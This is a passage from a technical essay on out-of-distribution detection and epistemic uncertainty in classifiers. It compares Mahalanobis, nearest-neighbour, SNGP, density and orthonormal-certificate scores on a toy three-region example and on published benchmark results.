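If confidence is a poor guide to distance, one can measure the distance directly. The Mahalanobis score, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced to deep learning in 2018, is

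$$s(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c),$$

where $z$ is the feature vector of $x$, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around their class averages. It is a squared distance in units of the data's own spread. A step in a direction in which the training features hardly vary counts for more than an equal step in a direction in which they vary a lot.

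In the example, the classes are "positive" and "negative", and nearly all the examples of both are at A. The variance along the line from A to B is about 0.004, since only 0.4% of the examples are at B. B therefore has a score of about $1/0.004=250$, while the average over the training examples is 1. With 100 times the data, the score is still 250, because the proportion of examples at each point hasn't changed. The features never vary in C's direction, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Adding a small constant to its diagonal fixes this, and the score at C becomes enormous.

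The result for B reverses if its four examples form their own class, because the class average then lies exactly on B and the score there is zero. Whether the score treats these examples as extremely foreign or perfectly familiar therefore depends on how someone defines the classes.

The local count has a small effect on real data, where the examples of a class differ from one another. If $\Sigma$ is known exactly, a new example of a class with $n$ training examples has an average squared distance of $D(1+1/n)$ from the estimated class average, where $D$ is the number of features. This distance is 25% larger for a class of four examples than for a very large class, but posterior variance would differ far more between the two.

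### The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun and colleagues tested this on learned features and found that it fails. Their alternative has no such assumption. They scale every feature vector to length 1, find the training example that is $k$-th closest to the input, and use the distance to it as the score:

$$s(x)=r_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

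Scaling the feature vectors lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. It helps because in-distribution images tend to have longer feature vectors than out-of-distribution images, which makes the unscaled distances between in-distribution images large.

All inputs within a region of the example have the same features, and any two regions are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart.

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
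|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ from 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| $k$ from 5 to 1,000 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| $k$ from 5 to 400, with 100 times the data | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

So $k$ acts as a hidden threshold on the number of examples in a region. Region B scores as familiar as A up to $k=4$, as it does under Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's method with a target of zero, and as foreign as C from $k=5$. No choice of $k$ gives B an intermediate score. Real features vary within a region, so the change would be more gradual, but $k$ would still determine roughly how many examples a region needs to score as familiar.

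Sun and colleagues choose the $k$ that detects best in a validation test: 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. ImageNet has about 1,000 training images per class. If a class had only four, its score at $k=1{,}000$ would depend mainly on how close the other classes are.

Setting the detection threshold from the training data can't separate B from C either. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which uses this detector, computes the $k$-th-neighbour distance of every training example, sets the threshold at the value that a chosen share of these distances exceed, and flags inputs whose distance is above it. With $k=5$ and a share of 5%, the threshold in the example is 0, and the detector flags both B and C. With a share of 0.1%, the threshold is 1.41, and the detector accepts both.

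How does the score depend on the amount of data when the features are spread out? The $k$-th-neighbour distance gives an estimate of the density,

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{n\,c\,r_k(z)^{m-1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $m$ the number of features and $c$ a constant. The numerator and $n$ give the share of the data within the distance $r_k$, and the rest of the denominator is the volume that this share occupies. If $k$ is fixed, $r_k$ depends on $n\hat p$, so the local count does affect it. The effect is tiny in high dimensions. With 512 features, 100 times as much data would shorten the distance by less than 1%. Real features usually vary in far fewer directions, but even with ten in the exponent the distance would shrink by only 37%.

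If $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, the effect disappears and the score depends only on density. Sun and colleagues scale $k$ this way when they search a random 1% of the ImageNet training images instead of all of them, reducing $k$ from 1,000 to 10. FPR95 rises only from 38.5% to 39.2%. The classifier had still learned from every image, so the score didn't miss a loss of knowledge here. But scaling $k$ with $n$ would hide such a loss if the training set itself had shrunk.

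Sun and colleagues also prove that their detector makes the same decisions as an optimal one that uses this density estimate. The proof assumes that foreign inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere the training density is below a cut-off. Because it already assumes that foreign inputs come from sparse regions, it can't justify rejecting inputs from those regions.

### Distance awareness

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that any good uncertainty estimate must account for an input's distance from the training data. They treat prediction as a minimax game in which the label distribution may be the worst possible one outside the region that the training data covers. The safest prediction there gives every class the same probability. The best overall prediction mixes this uniform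 distribution with the one the model has learned, and the learned distribution's weight is the probability that the input lies inside the region.

B lies inside, so the rule is to trust the model's 0.75. The derivation assumes that the model has learned the true label distribution wherever there is training data, but four examples can't ensure that. The derivation also has no middle category for places where the model has learned only a little.

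From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty must rise with distance from the training data, a property they call distance awareness. Formally, the uncertainty $u(x)$ must be an increasing function of the average squared distance between $x$ and the training data. This definition doesn't depend on the number of training points. For Euclidean distance, the average squared distance to a dataset equals the squared distance to its mean plus a constant, so if the data formed a ring, the definition taken literally would make uncertainty lowest at the empty centre. Liu and colleagues presumably meant something looser, since they cite the Gaussian process as a model with this property, and a Gaussian process doesn't behave that way.

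The method they propose, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), is better than the definition. It replaces the last layer of the network with an approximate Gaussian process. For two classes, the uncertainty about the layer's weights has the inverse covariance

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1}=I+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top,\qquad w_i=\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i),$$

where $\phi_i$ is a transformed feature vector of training example $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability for it. This is nearly the formula for Bayesian linear regression, with a weight $w_i$ on each example. The sum runs over all the examples, so the local count is back. Using the original one-hot features as $\phi_i$ gives the following values.

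| | Region A | Region B | Region C | B with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance to the data | 0.008 | 1.992 | 2 | 1.992 |
| Variance in SNGP's last layer | 0.005 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.013 |

By the definition, B is almost as foreign as C, however much data there is. In SNGP's last layer, B falls between A and C and moves closer to A as examples are added, as it should under the Bayesian measures.

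Because of the weight $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$, an example where the prediction is 99.9% adds only 0.001 to the sum. A region with 1,000 such examples, all cleanly labelled, would therefore have a variance of 0.5, about the same as B's. This is mostly a problem for people who use the variance itself as a score, because the variance is that of the logit, and near 99.9% even a large change in the logit barely changes the probability.

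For models that learn from an endless stream of data, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, suggest replacing the sum with a moving average over batches. This again turns the count into a density, because in the long run each region contributes in proportion to its share of a batch, however many examples the model has seen.

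A good last layer also doesn't help if earlier layers map different inputs to the same features, a problem called feature collapse. SNGP counters this with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can distort its input. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times as much as the input does, with $\alpha$ below 1, each block preserves at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the distance between two inputs. With 20 blocks and $\alpha=0.5$, the guaranteed minimum is about a millionth of the original distance. The guarantee is therefore weak for a deep network, though SNGP outperformed other single-model methods in Liu and colleagues' tests on images and text.

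### Density

A density score is the negative logarithm of an estimated probability density, usually of the features:

$$s(x)=-\ln p(z).$$

Replacing the density with the shares of the three regions gives scores of 0.004 at A, 5.5 at B and infinity at C. B correctly falls between the other two, but its score stays at 5.5 however large the dataset becomes.

The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of the training data, adds to the problem for B. The detector rejects the 5% of the data with the lowest density, and B accounts for only 0.4%. It could therefore reject a dozen regions like B and still accept 95% of the data.

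Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose a measurement $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that its density is the same everywhere in that range. If we record $y=x^2$ instead, the density of $y$ is $1/(2\sqrt y)$, which is 5 for an object with $x=0.1$ and about 0.56 for an object with $x=0.9$. The second object now has one ninth the density of the first, although the objects haven't changed. Li and colleagues note that the ratio of two densities, such as the one in the ideal detector, stays the same because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

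The level of detail matters as much as the coordinates. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the frequency of every breed therefore rates any dog as far more out-of-distribution than any cat, while a model that only distinguishes dogs from cats rates them the same. The local count of training examples also depends on the level of detail. Four photographs of a rare breed may count as four examples or, if other breeds are informative about it, as several thousand.

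A more accurate density can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true density gives high scores to inputs far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far to the left, gives high scores only to inputs on the right, where the foreign ones are, and its AUROC is 0.92. They found the same pattern in ImageNet features, where a Gaussian density model got steadily better at detecting foreign images as they made it fit the familiar ones worse.

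### Partial repairs

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty combines two of the scores above. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, weights the Gaussians by class size and uses the resulting density to measure epistemic uncertainty. Where the density is high, it uses the entropy of the class probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty. In the example, this clearly improves on entropy alone. A has high density and high entropy, so the method attributes its uncertainty to noise, while it identifies B as poorly known because its density is low. But the density still doesn't reflect the size of the dataset. Very small classes are also a problem, because four examples vary in at most three directions around their average, which is too few to determine the shape of a Gaussian in hundreds of dimensions.

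*Posterior Network* brings in the size of the dataset. A neural network first maps the input to a short vector $z$, and a separate density model for each class then gives a pseudo-count, which is the number of training examples in the class times the class's density at $z$:

$$\beta_c=N_c\,p(z\mid c).$$

The method adds these pseudo-counts to a prior count of 1 per class and treats the result like the label counts in a Bayesian analysis. At B, with shares in place of densities, the pseudo-counts are $703\times\tfrac{3}{703}=3$ for the positive class and $301\times\tfrac{1}{301}=1$ for the negative class. These equal the actual label counts, so the method's output is exactly the Bayesian posterior, with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.18. At C the pseudo-counts are zero, so the output is just the prior. With 100 times the data, the pseudo-counts at B are 300 and 100.

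Each density must integrate to 1, so the pseudo-counts over the whole space add up to the number of training examples. *Posterior Network* calls this a certainty budget. Raising confidence in one place must lower it somewhere else, so the model can't be highly confident over unlimited areas far from the data.

The local count is $N\,p\,V$, as in kernel regression, but the formula in effect sets the volume $V$ to 1. The result therefore depends on the scale of $z$, which the network learns during training. If $z$ has six components, doubling the scale of each divides every density by $2^6=64$. B's four examples then count as 0.06, and the method's output indicates near-total ignorance. *Posterior Network* adds a normalisation step after the network to make training more stable. This also keeps the overall spread roughly constant, but it doesn't determine how tightly the examples in a particular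 region lie together. I therefore think the pseudo-counts are best read as relative. They should grow correctly with the dataset if the features stay the same, but a value of 4 doesn't reliably mean four examples.

In a Bayesian mixture model, the uncertainty about the density model depends on the number of training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner, 2025) applies such a model to laser scans of streets. It describes the pixels of each of 19 classes with two Gaussians over 32 features. It computes a posterior distribution over the mean and variance of each Gaussian, rather than fixing them, and draws 20 versions of the whole model. Each version predicts a class for a pixel, and the pixel's score is the entropy of the 20 predicted classes.

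The mean of a Gaussian with spread $\sigma$ and $n$ examples has a posterior standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n+1}$ under a prior worth one example. That is $0.45\sigma$ for four examples and $0.03\sigma$ for a thousand, so the versions differ more where a component has few examples. Because $n$ counts the examples in the whole component, a sparse spot within a well-filled component gets no extra uncertainty. Even when the versions differ, their votes may all agree for a sparse region or foreign object that is much closer to one class than to any other.

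On objects from outside the 19 classes, such as trash bins and animals, the method reached an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.876 for a plain mixture model and 0.730 for the predictive entropy of a deep ensemble. Most of the gain over the ensemble came with the mixture model, and only about 0.034 came from the uncertainty about its parameters. The test doesn't separate rare objects from common ones, so it can't show whether this smaller gain comes from sparse regions.

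### What experiments show about these scores

The calculations above take the features as given, but Li and colleagues show that the features are often the weak point. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because nothing in the training had required the network to tell the two apart.

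Methods based on counts cannot fix this problem. If a dog photograph's features fall among those of cats, the pseudo-count in *Posterior Network* includes all the nearby cat photographs, so even an accurate count does not measure how much of the training data resembles the dog.

To find out how much of the error is avoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet photographs and foreign ones, which a real detector could never do. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder foreign sets. They also restricted the Mahalanobis score to the directions that best separated a given foreign set from ImageNet. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others, so one can't choose the right directions without knowing what the foreign inputs will be.

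Scores based on class outputs also performed poorly when Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet-trained networks on three out-of-distribution sets: textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which consists of ImageNet-style photographs of other classes. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for entropy, energy and the largest logit.

In another test, they selected ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given several labels, for instance because the photographs showed several objects. The networks were much less certain about these than about other familiar images, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. This is the problem of region A on a large scale. The images are familiar but their labels are ambiguous, and a score based on class outputs cannot distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity. In an example of the opposite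 error, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

These are serious failures, but they don't make the scores useless. Li and colleagues themselves describe simple scores such as MSP as highly competitive, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks, and find that detection generally improves as networks become more accurate. Sun and colleagues compared the main scores on one network per dataset, averaged over five foreign sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet:

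| Score | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.909 | 57.7% | 0.820 | 67.0% |
| Energy | 0.931 | 38.0% | 0.862 | 58.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.865 | 37.9% | 0.555 | 87.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.946 | 29.2% | 0.844 | 54.7% |

The nearest-neighbour score performs best on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the energy score has a higher AUROC, but the nearest-neighbour score has a lower FPR95. The training method can matter more than the choice of score. With a network trained to give images of the same class similar representations, the nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 0.909 and an FPR95 of 38.5% on ImageNet.

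If the task is to detect airplanes in a stream of cat and dog images, an AUROC above 0.9 is a good reason to use a score that takes milliseconds to compute. But that AUROC is very weak evidence about how well the score works in sparse regions. If a region contains 0.4% of the familiar inputs, switching from accepting all of them to rejecting all of them changes the AUROC by at most 0.004.

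## Orthonormal certificates: functions trained to be zero on the training data

The method of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz also starts from the features of a trained classifier. It trains functions called orthonormal certificates to output zero on the training data's features, rather than computing a distance or density from them, and treats a large output on a new input as epistemic uncertainty. The method needs only one classifier, whereas many other estimates of epistemic uncertainty need several networks or several random versions of one.

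Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz hold that epistemic uncertainty is inversely proportional to the density of training examples, which would make region B 250 times as uncertain as region A. The certificates are trained to output zero in both regions, so any difference in estimated uncertainty must come from another part of the method.

### From many classifiers to a set of linear functions

The idea behind orthonormal certificates comes from a thought experiment. Suppose someone trains one classifier to output 0 for cats and 1 for airplanes, and another to output 0 for cats and 1 for trucks. The two may draw very different boundaries, because each only has to separate cats from one alternative, but both output 0 for cats. Now imagine a huge collection of such classifiers, each trained to separate cats from a different alternative. They all output roughly 0 on a new photo of a cat, but at least some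 of them should output something else on a photo of a toaster.

Nobody has examples of every alternative to cats. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz therefore drop the alternatives and keep only what the classifiers have in common, the output of zero on the familiar data. The method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way, freeze it, and compute the feature vector $\phi(x_i)$ of each training example.
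2. Create $k$ certificates. In the basic version, each is a linear function $c_j^\top\phi(x)$, and the vectors $c_j$ form the columns of a matrix $C$.
3. Adjust $C$ to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(C^\top\phi(x_i),\,0\big)+\lambda\,\lVert C^\top C-I\rVert.$$

4. Score a new input by the squared length of the vector of certificate outputs,

$$s(x)=\lVert C^\top\phi(x)\rVert^2=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(c_j^\top\phi(x)\big)^2.$$

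5. Set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores of familiar inputs.

The first term of the objective penalises any nonzero output on the training data. On its own it would be useless, because a matrix $C$ full of zeros satisfies it and gives every input a score of zero. The second term prevents this by penalising departures of $C^\top C$ from the identity matrix. When the two are equal, every certificate has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, so the certificates can't shrink to zero or duplicate one another.

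The labels $y_i$ don't appear in the objective. They influence the certificates only through the features, which the classifier learned from labelled data.

### Directions in which the data hardly vary

With squared loss, one can work out what the certificates learn. Suppose the network has two features, and the second is exactly twice the first in every training example, as in (1, 2) or (3, 6). The certificate $c=(2,-1)/\sqrt5$ has length 1 and outputs zero on all of these examples, so it has in effect learned the rule that the second feature is twice the first. A new input with features (2, 1) breaks this rule and gets a score of $3^2/5=1.8$.

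In general, a certificate $c$ has an average squared output on the training data of

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(c^\top\phi(x_i)\big)^2=c^\top M c,\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_i\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top.$$

Among vectors of length 1, this is smallest for the eigenvector of $M$ with the smallest eigenvalue. If there are $k$ certificates, they span the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz point out the link to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. People usually keep those directions and discard the rest. The certificates do the opposite and keep the directions in which the training features are closest to constant. (Strictly, they keep the directions closest to zero, because the formula doesn't subtract the mean first.)

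### How the three regions score

In the three-region example, $M$ is a diagonal matrix with the regions' shares of the data on its diagonal (0.996 for A, 0.004 for B and 0 for C). A single certificate points at C, where its loss is zero. A second certificate must be perpendicular to the first, so it lies in the plane of A and B. It points at B, because its loss is 0.004 there and would be 0.996 at A. A third certificate must be perpendicular to both, so it points at A.

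| | Region A | Region B | Region C | B with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certificate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two certificates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three certificates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance in Bayesian linear regression | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0025 |

With one certificate, B is rated as familiar as A. Adding a second makes B as foreign as C, with a score of 1 even though the target there is zero, because the second certificate must be orthogonal to the first and no better solution is available. B is never rated between A and C.

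The number of certificates thus acts as a hidden cut-off, much like $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score. The nearest-neighbour cut-off applies to the number of examples, so B becomes familiar once it has enough of them. The certificates, however, rank directions by their share of the data, and B's share stays at 0.4% however large the dataset becomes. With two certificates, the score at B therefore stays at 1 as the training set grows, whereas Lahlou and colleagues consider it desirable for a measure of epistemic uncertainty to fall towards zero.

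As with the nearest-neighbour score, no detection threshold can separate B from C when both have the same score. Rescaling the score doesn't help either. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) passes an uncertainty score through a learned function, partly to correct errors in the score, and then combines the result with the class probabilities. The learned function can change the scores, but it must give two regions with equal scores the same result.

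The features of real regions are rarely at right angles to one another, so B could also get an intermediate score because of its angle to A. If B's features were (0.8, 0.6, 0), closer to A's direction, two certificates would give it a score of about 0.36, which measures that angle. Four hundred examples in B would produce the same score as four, as long as B's share of the data stayed the same.

The calculation also shows that a linear certificate that is zero on the training data is zero on the whole span of the training features, meaning everything one can reach by adding and scaling them, and not just on the support of the data. In the two-feature example, an input at (1000, 2000) scores zero, although it may be hundreds of times further out than any training example. An input whose features are all zero scores zero under any set of linear certificates, whatever the training data were.

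If each certificate has an offset, so that it outputs $c_j^\top\phi(x)+b_j$, it no longer has to output zero at the zero vector, and the results for B change. Two certificates with offsets can output zero at both A and B, and C then scores 1.5. With three, the score becomes the squared distance from the average training example, which is almost 0 at A, 1.98 at B and 1.99 at C. B therefore still switches from familiar to foreign, but one certificate later than it does without offsets. The third-party library purestochastic can build certificates from a standard network layer that includes offsets by default, so this choice is easy to miss.

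### When the right angles are only approximate

The table assumes certificates that are exactly perpendicular and of length 1. The training objective only encourages this, with a strength $\lambda$ that the user chooses. A reviewer of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's paper asked how sensitive the method is to $\lambda$ and whether they had tried a hard constraint instead. In the three-region example, B's score depends heavily on $\lambda$.

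Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, write the penalty as a squared norm, which makes the calculation simple. Suppose there are at least as many certificates as features, and let $m_j$ be the average squared value of the training features along the $j$-th eigenvector $v_j$ of $M$. The score then has the form $\sum_j w_j\,(v_j^\top\phi(x))^2$, and training chooses each weight $w_j$ to minimise $w_jm_j+\lambda(w_j-1)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

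$$w_j=\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{m_j}{2\lambda}\Big).$$

A direction without data keeps its full weight of 1, and the weight shrinks as the share of the data in that direction grows. With $\lambda=0.01$, the scores are 0 at A, 0.80 at B and 1 at C, so a soft penalty can put B between A and C. But with $\lambda=0.001$, B scores 0, and with $\lambda=1$, it scores 0.998 while A rises to 0.50.

The intermediate score still depends on density rather than the local count. If A and B both get 100 times as much data, B's score stays at 0.80. If A alone grows to 100,000 examples while B keeps its four, B's score rises to 0.998.

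The cause is the factor $1/n$ in front of the sum, which turns counts into shares. Without it, $m_j$ would be the number of examples in each region. With $\lambda=10$, the scores would be 0 at A, 0.80 at B and 1 at C, and B's score would fall to 0 once it had 20 examples. Removing the factor would therefore make the score respond to the local count, at least in the example, though $\lambda$ would set the count at which a region's score reaches 0.

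The number of certificates matters for another reason. If there are as many of them as features and they are exactly orthonormal, then $CC^\top=I$ and

$$\lVert C^\top\phi(x)\rVert^2=\phi(x)^\top CC^\top\phi(x)=\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2.$$

The score is the squared length of the feature vector, so training the certificates does not affect it. That would be a poor score on ImageNet, where Sun and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have *longer* feature vectors than unfamiliar ones.

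This case is plausible. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz report using 100 or 1,000 certificates in their experiments, and a common image network such as ResNet-18 has 512 features. A 512-dimensional space can't contain 1,000 perpendicular directions, so the penalty can never reach zero, and a strong penalty again produces the squared length of the features. In the linear version with squared loss, this many certificates can learn something about the data only if the penalty is weak enough for some weights to drop below 1.

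The penalty is very weak in an independent reimplementation, *AANN 28/03/2024* (Zarebski, 2024), which trains 1,000 certificates on 400 features. The code averages the squared outputs over all certificates and the penalty over all million entries of $C^\top C-I$, then multiplies the penalty by 0.01. By the same calculation as above, the optimal weight is zero for any direction in which the average squared feature exceeds 0.00002. If training reached this optimum on the three-region example, B would look foreign only if it held fewer than one example in 50,000.

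All these calculations assume squared loss. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz allow other losses, and a reviewer of their paper complained that the released code had two loss options and that it was unclear which one the detection experiments used. The purestochastic library uses the same loss as the original prediction task.

### The theorem

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz support the method with a theorem about Gaussian features. For familiar inputs, the theorem bounds the probability that the score exceeds its average by $t$ or more. It gives a similar bound for foreign inputs from another Gaussian distribution.

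The printed bound is wrong even in the simplest case, a single certificate whose output $u$ on familiar inputs has a standard Gaussian distribution. The score $u^2$ then has an average of 1, and by the theorem it should exceed that average by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2}$. For $t=4$, this bound is about 0.0003. But $u^2$ is at least 5 whenever $|u|$ is at least 2.24, which happens with probability 0.025, about 75 times the bound. For $t=9$, the bound is around $3\times10^{-18}$, while the true probability is 0.0016.

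A bound of this form holds for a function of a Gaussian variable if the function's slope never exceeds 1. This is true of the length $|u|$ but not of $u^2$, whose slope grows with $u$. The result therefore holds if the squared length of the certificate outputs is replaced with the length itself. This matters little in practice, because the method sets its threshold from the actual scores of familiar inputs, not from the theorem.

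Even a corrected bound wouldn't show that foreign inputs get high scores. A reviewer of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz noted that an upper bound that grows without limit is no evidence that the quantity below it grows too. The average scores are more informative, and they are easy to compute exactly. If foreign features have mean $\mu'$ and covariance $\Sigma'$, their average score is

$$\lVert C^\top\mu'\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}(C^\top\Sigma'C).$$

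A shift of 3 units adds 9 to the average score if it is along a certificate, and nothing if it is perpendicular to all of them. So the method works on foreign inputs that differ from the training data in directions where those data hardly vary. Whether real foreign inputs do so has to be tested.

Neither the theorem nor this formula includes the size of the training set. Both describe fixed certificates and known distributions, so they don't measure how much a model has learned about a sparse region.

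### Tests with half of the classes held out

The main detection experiments used four image datasets with ten classes each. For each dataset, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz trained a classifier on five of the classes and treated the other five as out-of-distribution. The certificates reached an AUROC of 0.83 on CIFAR-10, 0.92 on Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), 0.95 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.91 on SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street).

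These figures are lower than the 0.946 that nearest neighbours achieved on CIFAR-10 in the previous section, but that test used images from different datasets. Here the foreign images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, with the same cameras and style, so a detector can't exploit differences in either. However, a reviewer of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's paper thought this design made the results harder to compare with other work, and asked for at least one test across datasets.

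The comparison included the entropy of the class probabilities and BALD, which is the mutual information between label and parameters, estimated from several random versions of a network. It also included an oracle that had access to the foreign classes during training. A real detector has no such access, so the oracle serves as an upper bound on performance.

The certificates' advantage over ordinary scores was small, and on SVHN they reached only 0.91, compared with 0.93 for both entropy and the maximum softmax probability. The same reviewer observed that the certificates usually fell within one standard deviation of the baselines and that the claim of state-of-the-art performance was exaggerated, which seems fair. Still, the certificates roughly match the baselines without using the class probabilities, so they clearly extract useful information from the features.

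Zarebski repeated the MNIST test in a simpler form, with the digits 0 to 4 as familiar and 5 to 9 as foreign. The classifier was more than 99% accurate, and the certificates reached an AUROC of 0.88, below the original 0.95. Zarebski did very little tuning, so the gap probably reflects the method's sensitivity to its settings more than a flaw in the original result.

None of these experiments varied the number of examples in a region. In all four datasets, each familiar class has thousands of training images and each held-out class has none, so the tests compare A with C and leave out B. A simple extension would cut one of the five familiar classes to 400 images, then 40, then 4, and record its score each time.

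### Later uses

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz tested the certificates at a larger scale, on ImageNet. They grouped its 1,000 classes into a tree by the similarity of their average features, then trained on 266 classes from one side of the tree and used 266 from the other side as out-of-distribution data. They describe the certificates as a special case of random network distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with random weights. For certificates, the teacher outputs zero for every input.

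The benchmark compared eight training methods, each alone and in ensembles of five. MIMO and ensembles of ordinary classifiers performed best. MIMO is a single network that receives several images at once and predicts a label for each. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method except MIMO systematically beat ordinary classifiers with calibrated probabilities. The certificates, which had performed about as well as simple baselines on small datasets, thus had no clear lead on a large one.

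*Complementing Semi-Supervised Learning with Uncertainty Quantification* (Kazemi, 2022) uses certificates to improve semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Kazemi adds the certificate score of the unlabelled images to the training loss, so that the network learns features on which these images look familiar. In a network trained only on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the scores of labelled and unlabelled images have clearly different distributions, but training with the new loss makes them similar. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, the complete method, which also includes a loss for aleatoric uncertainty, reached 79.32% accuracy, compared with 78.11% for the best earlier result.

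This is a sensible way to make a network treat two sets of images alike, but a low score on an unlabelled image no longer indicates that the network has learned much about it, because training has pushed the score down directly. If region C received a thousand unlabelled examples, the same procedure would lower its score without any labels from C.

The purestochastic library trains the predictor first and then the certificates, but the default number of training rounds for the certificates is zero. A user who doesn't change this setting gets scores from random linear functions.

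The method seems to have had limited influence on more recent comparisons. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz leave it out when they list examples of epistemic estimates, even though Lopez-Paz co-invented it. The CIFAR-10 comparison by Paplhám and colleagues covers eleven methods, including SNGP, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty and deep ensembles, but not certificates. It ranks methods both by OOD detection and by how well their epistemic estimates track excess risk, so including certificates would have tested them more directly than any existing test has.

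### When zero is the right target

The best defence of the method is that a classifier deciding whether to answer or abstain only needs to know whether an input belongs to a known class. For that decision, zero is the correct score for a rare cat, because it is still a cat. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz argue more broadly that epistemic uncertainty relates to the density of the inputs, but that estimating the whole density is neither feasible nor necessary in practice, and that simpler estimates suffice.

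Certificates are simple. With 512 features and 100 certificates, scoring an image adds about 51,000 multiplications to the classifier's own work. The detector doesn't have to store any training examples, and it needs no foreign data. Its main weakness is that it relies on the classifier's features. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz warn that classifiers tend to discard whatever is irrelevant to telling their classes apart, including information that could have revealed a foreign input, and they see an advantage in building an uncertainty estimate from scratch.

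There is also a stronger, mathematical argument for the certificate score. In Bayesian linear regression, as the label noise shrinks towards zero, the remaining variance approaches 0 in every direction with at least one example and stays at 1 in every direction with none. The variance of a prediction then equals the squared length of the part of $\phi(x)$ that lies outside the span of the training features. This equals the certificate score if the certificates are orthonormal and there is one for each direction without examples. The score is therefore the correct Bayesian measure of uncertainty when the labels are a noise-free linear function of the features.

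Region B has conflicting labels, so the noise-free case does not apply and a score of zero there is at best an approximation. The defence also requires the right number of certificates, $k$. In the example $k$ is one, but the features of a real network usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so whoever chooses $k$ has to decide how little variation counts as empty rather than sparse.

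## Detectors with proven guarantees

The word "certificate" has two unrelated meanings in this field. An orthonormal certificate is a trained function, while a certified detector has a mathematical proof about part of its behaviour. The proof may guarantee low confidence far from the training data, low confidence in a small neighbourhood of known outliers, or a limit on false alarms. These guarantees place almost no restriction on the score for region B.

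### Low confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues' theorem about overconfident ReLU networks left open how to repair them without giving up the network. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, mix the network's output with a uniform guess over the $K$ classes:

$$p(y\mid x)=w(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)+\big(1-w(x)\big)\frac1K,\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{id}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{ood}}(x)}.$$

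Meinke and Hein call the method Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). The weight $w(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution if there are $\lambda$ out-of-distribution inputs for every in-distribution one. It depends on the same density ratio as the ideal detector in the first section. They estimate both densities from data, using a large collection of miscellaneous images for the out-of-distribution density, and set $\lambda$ to 1.

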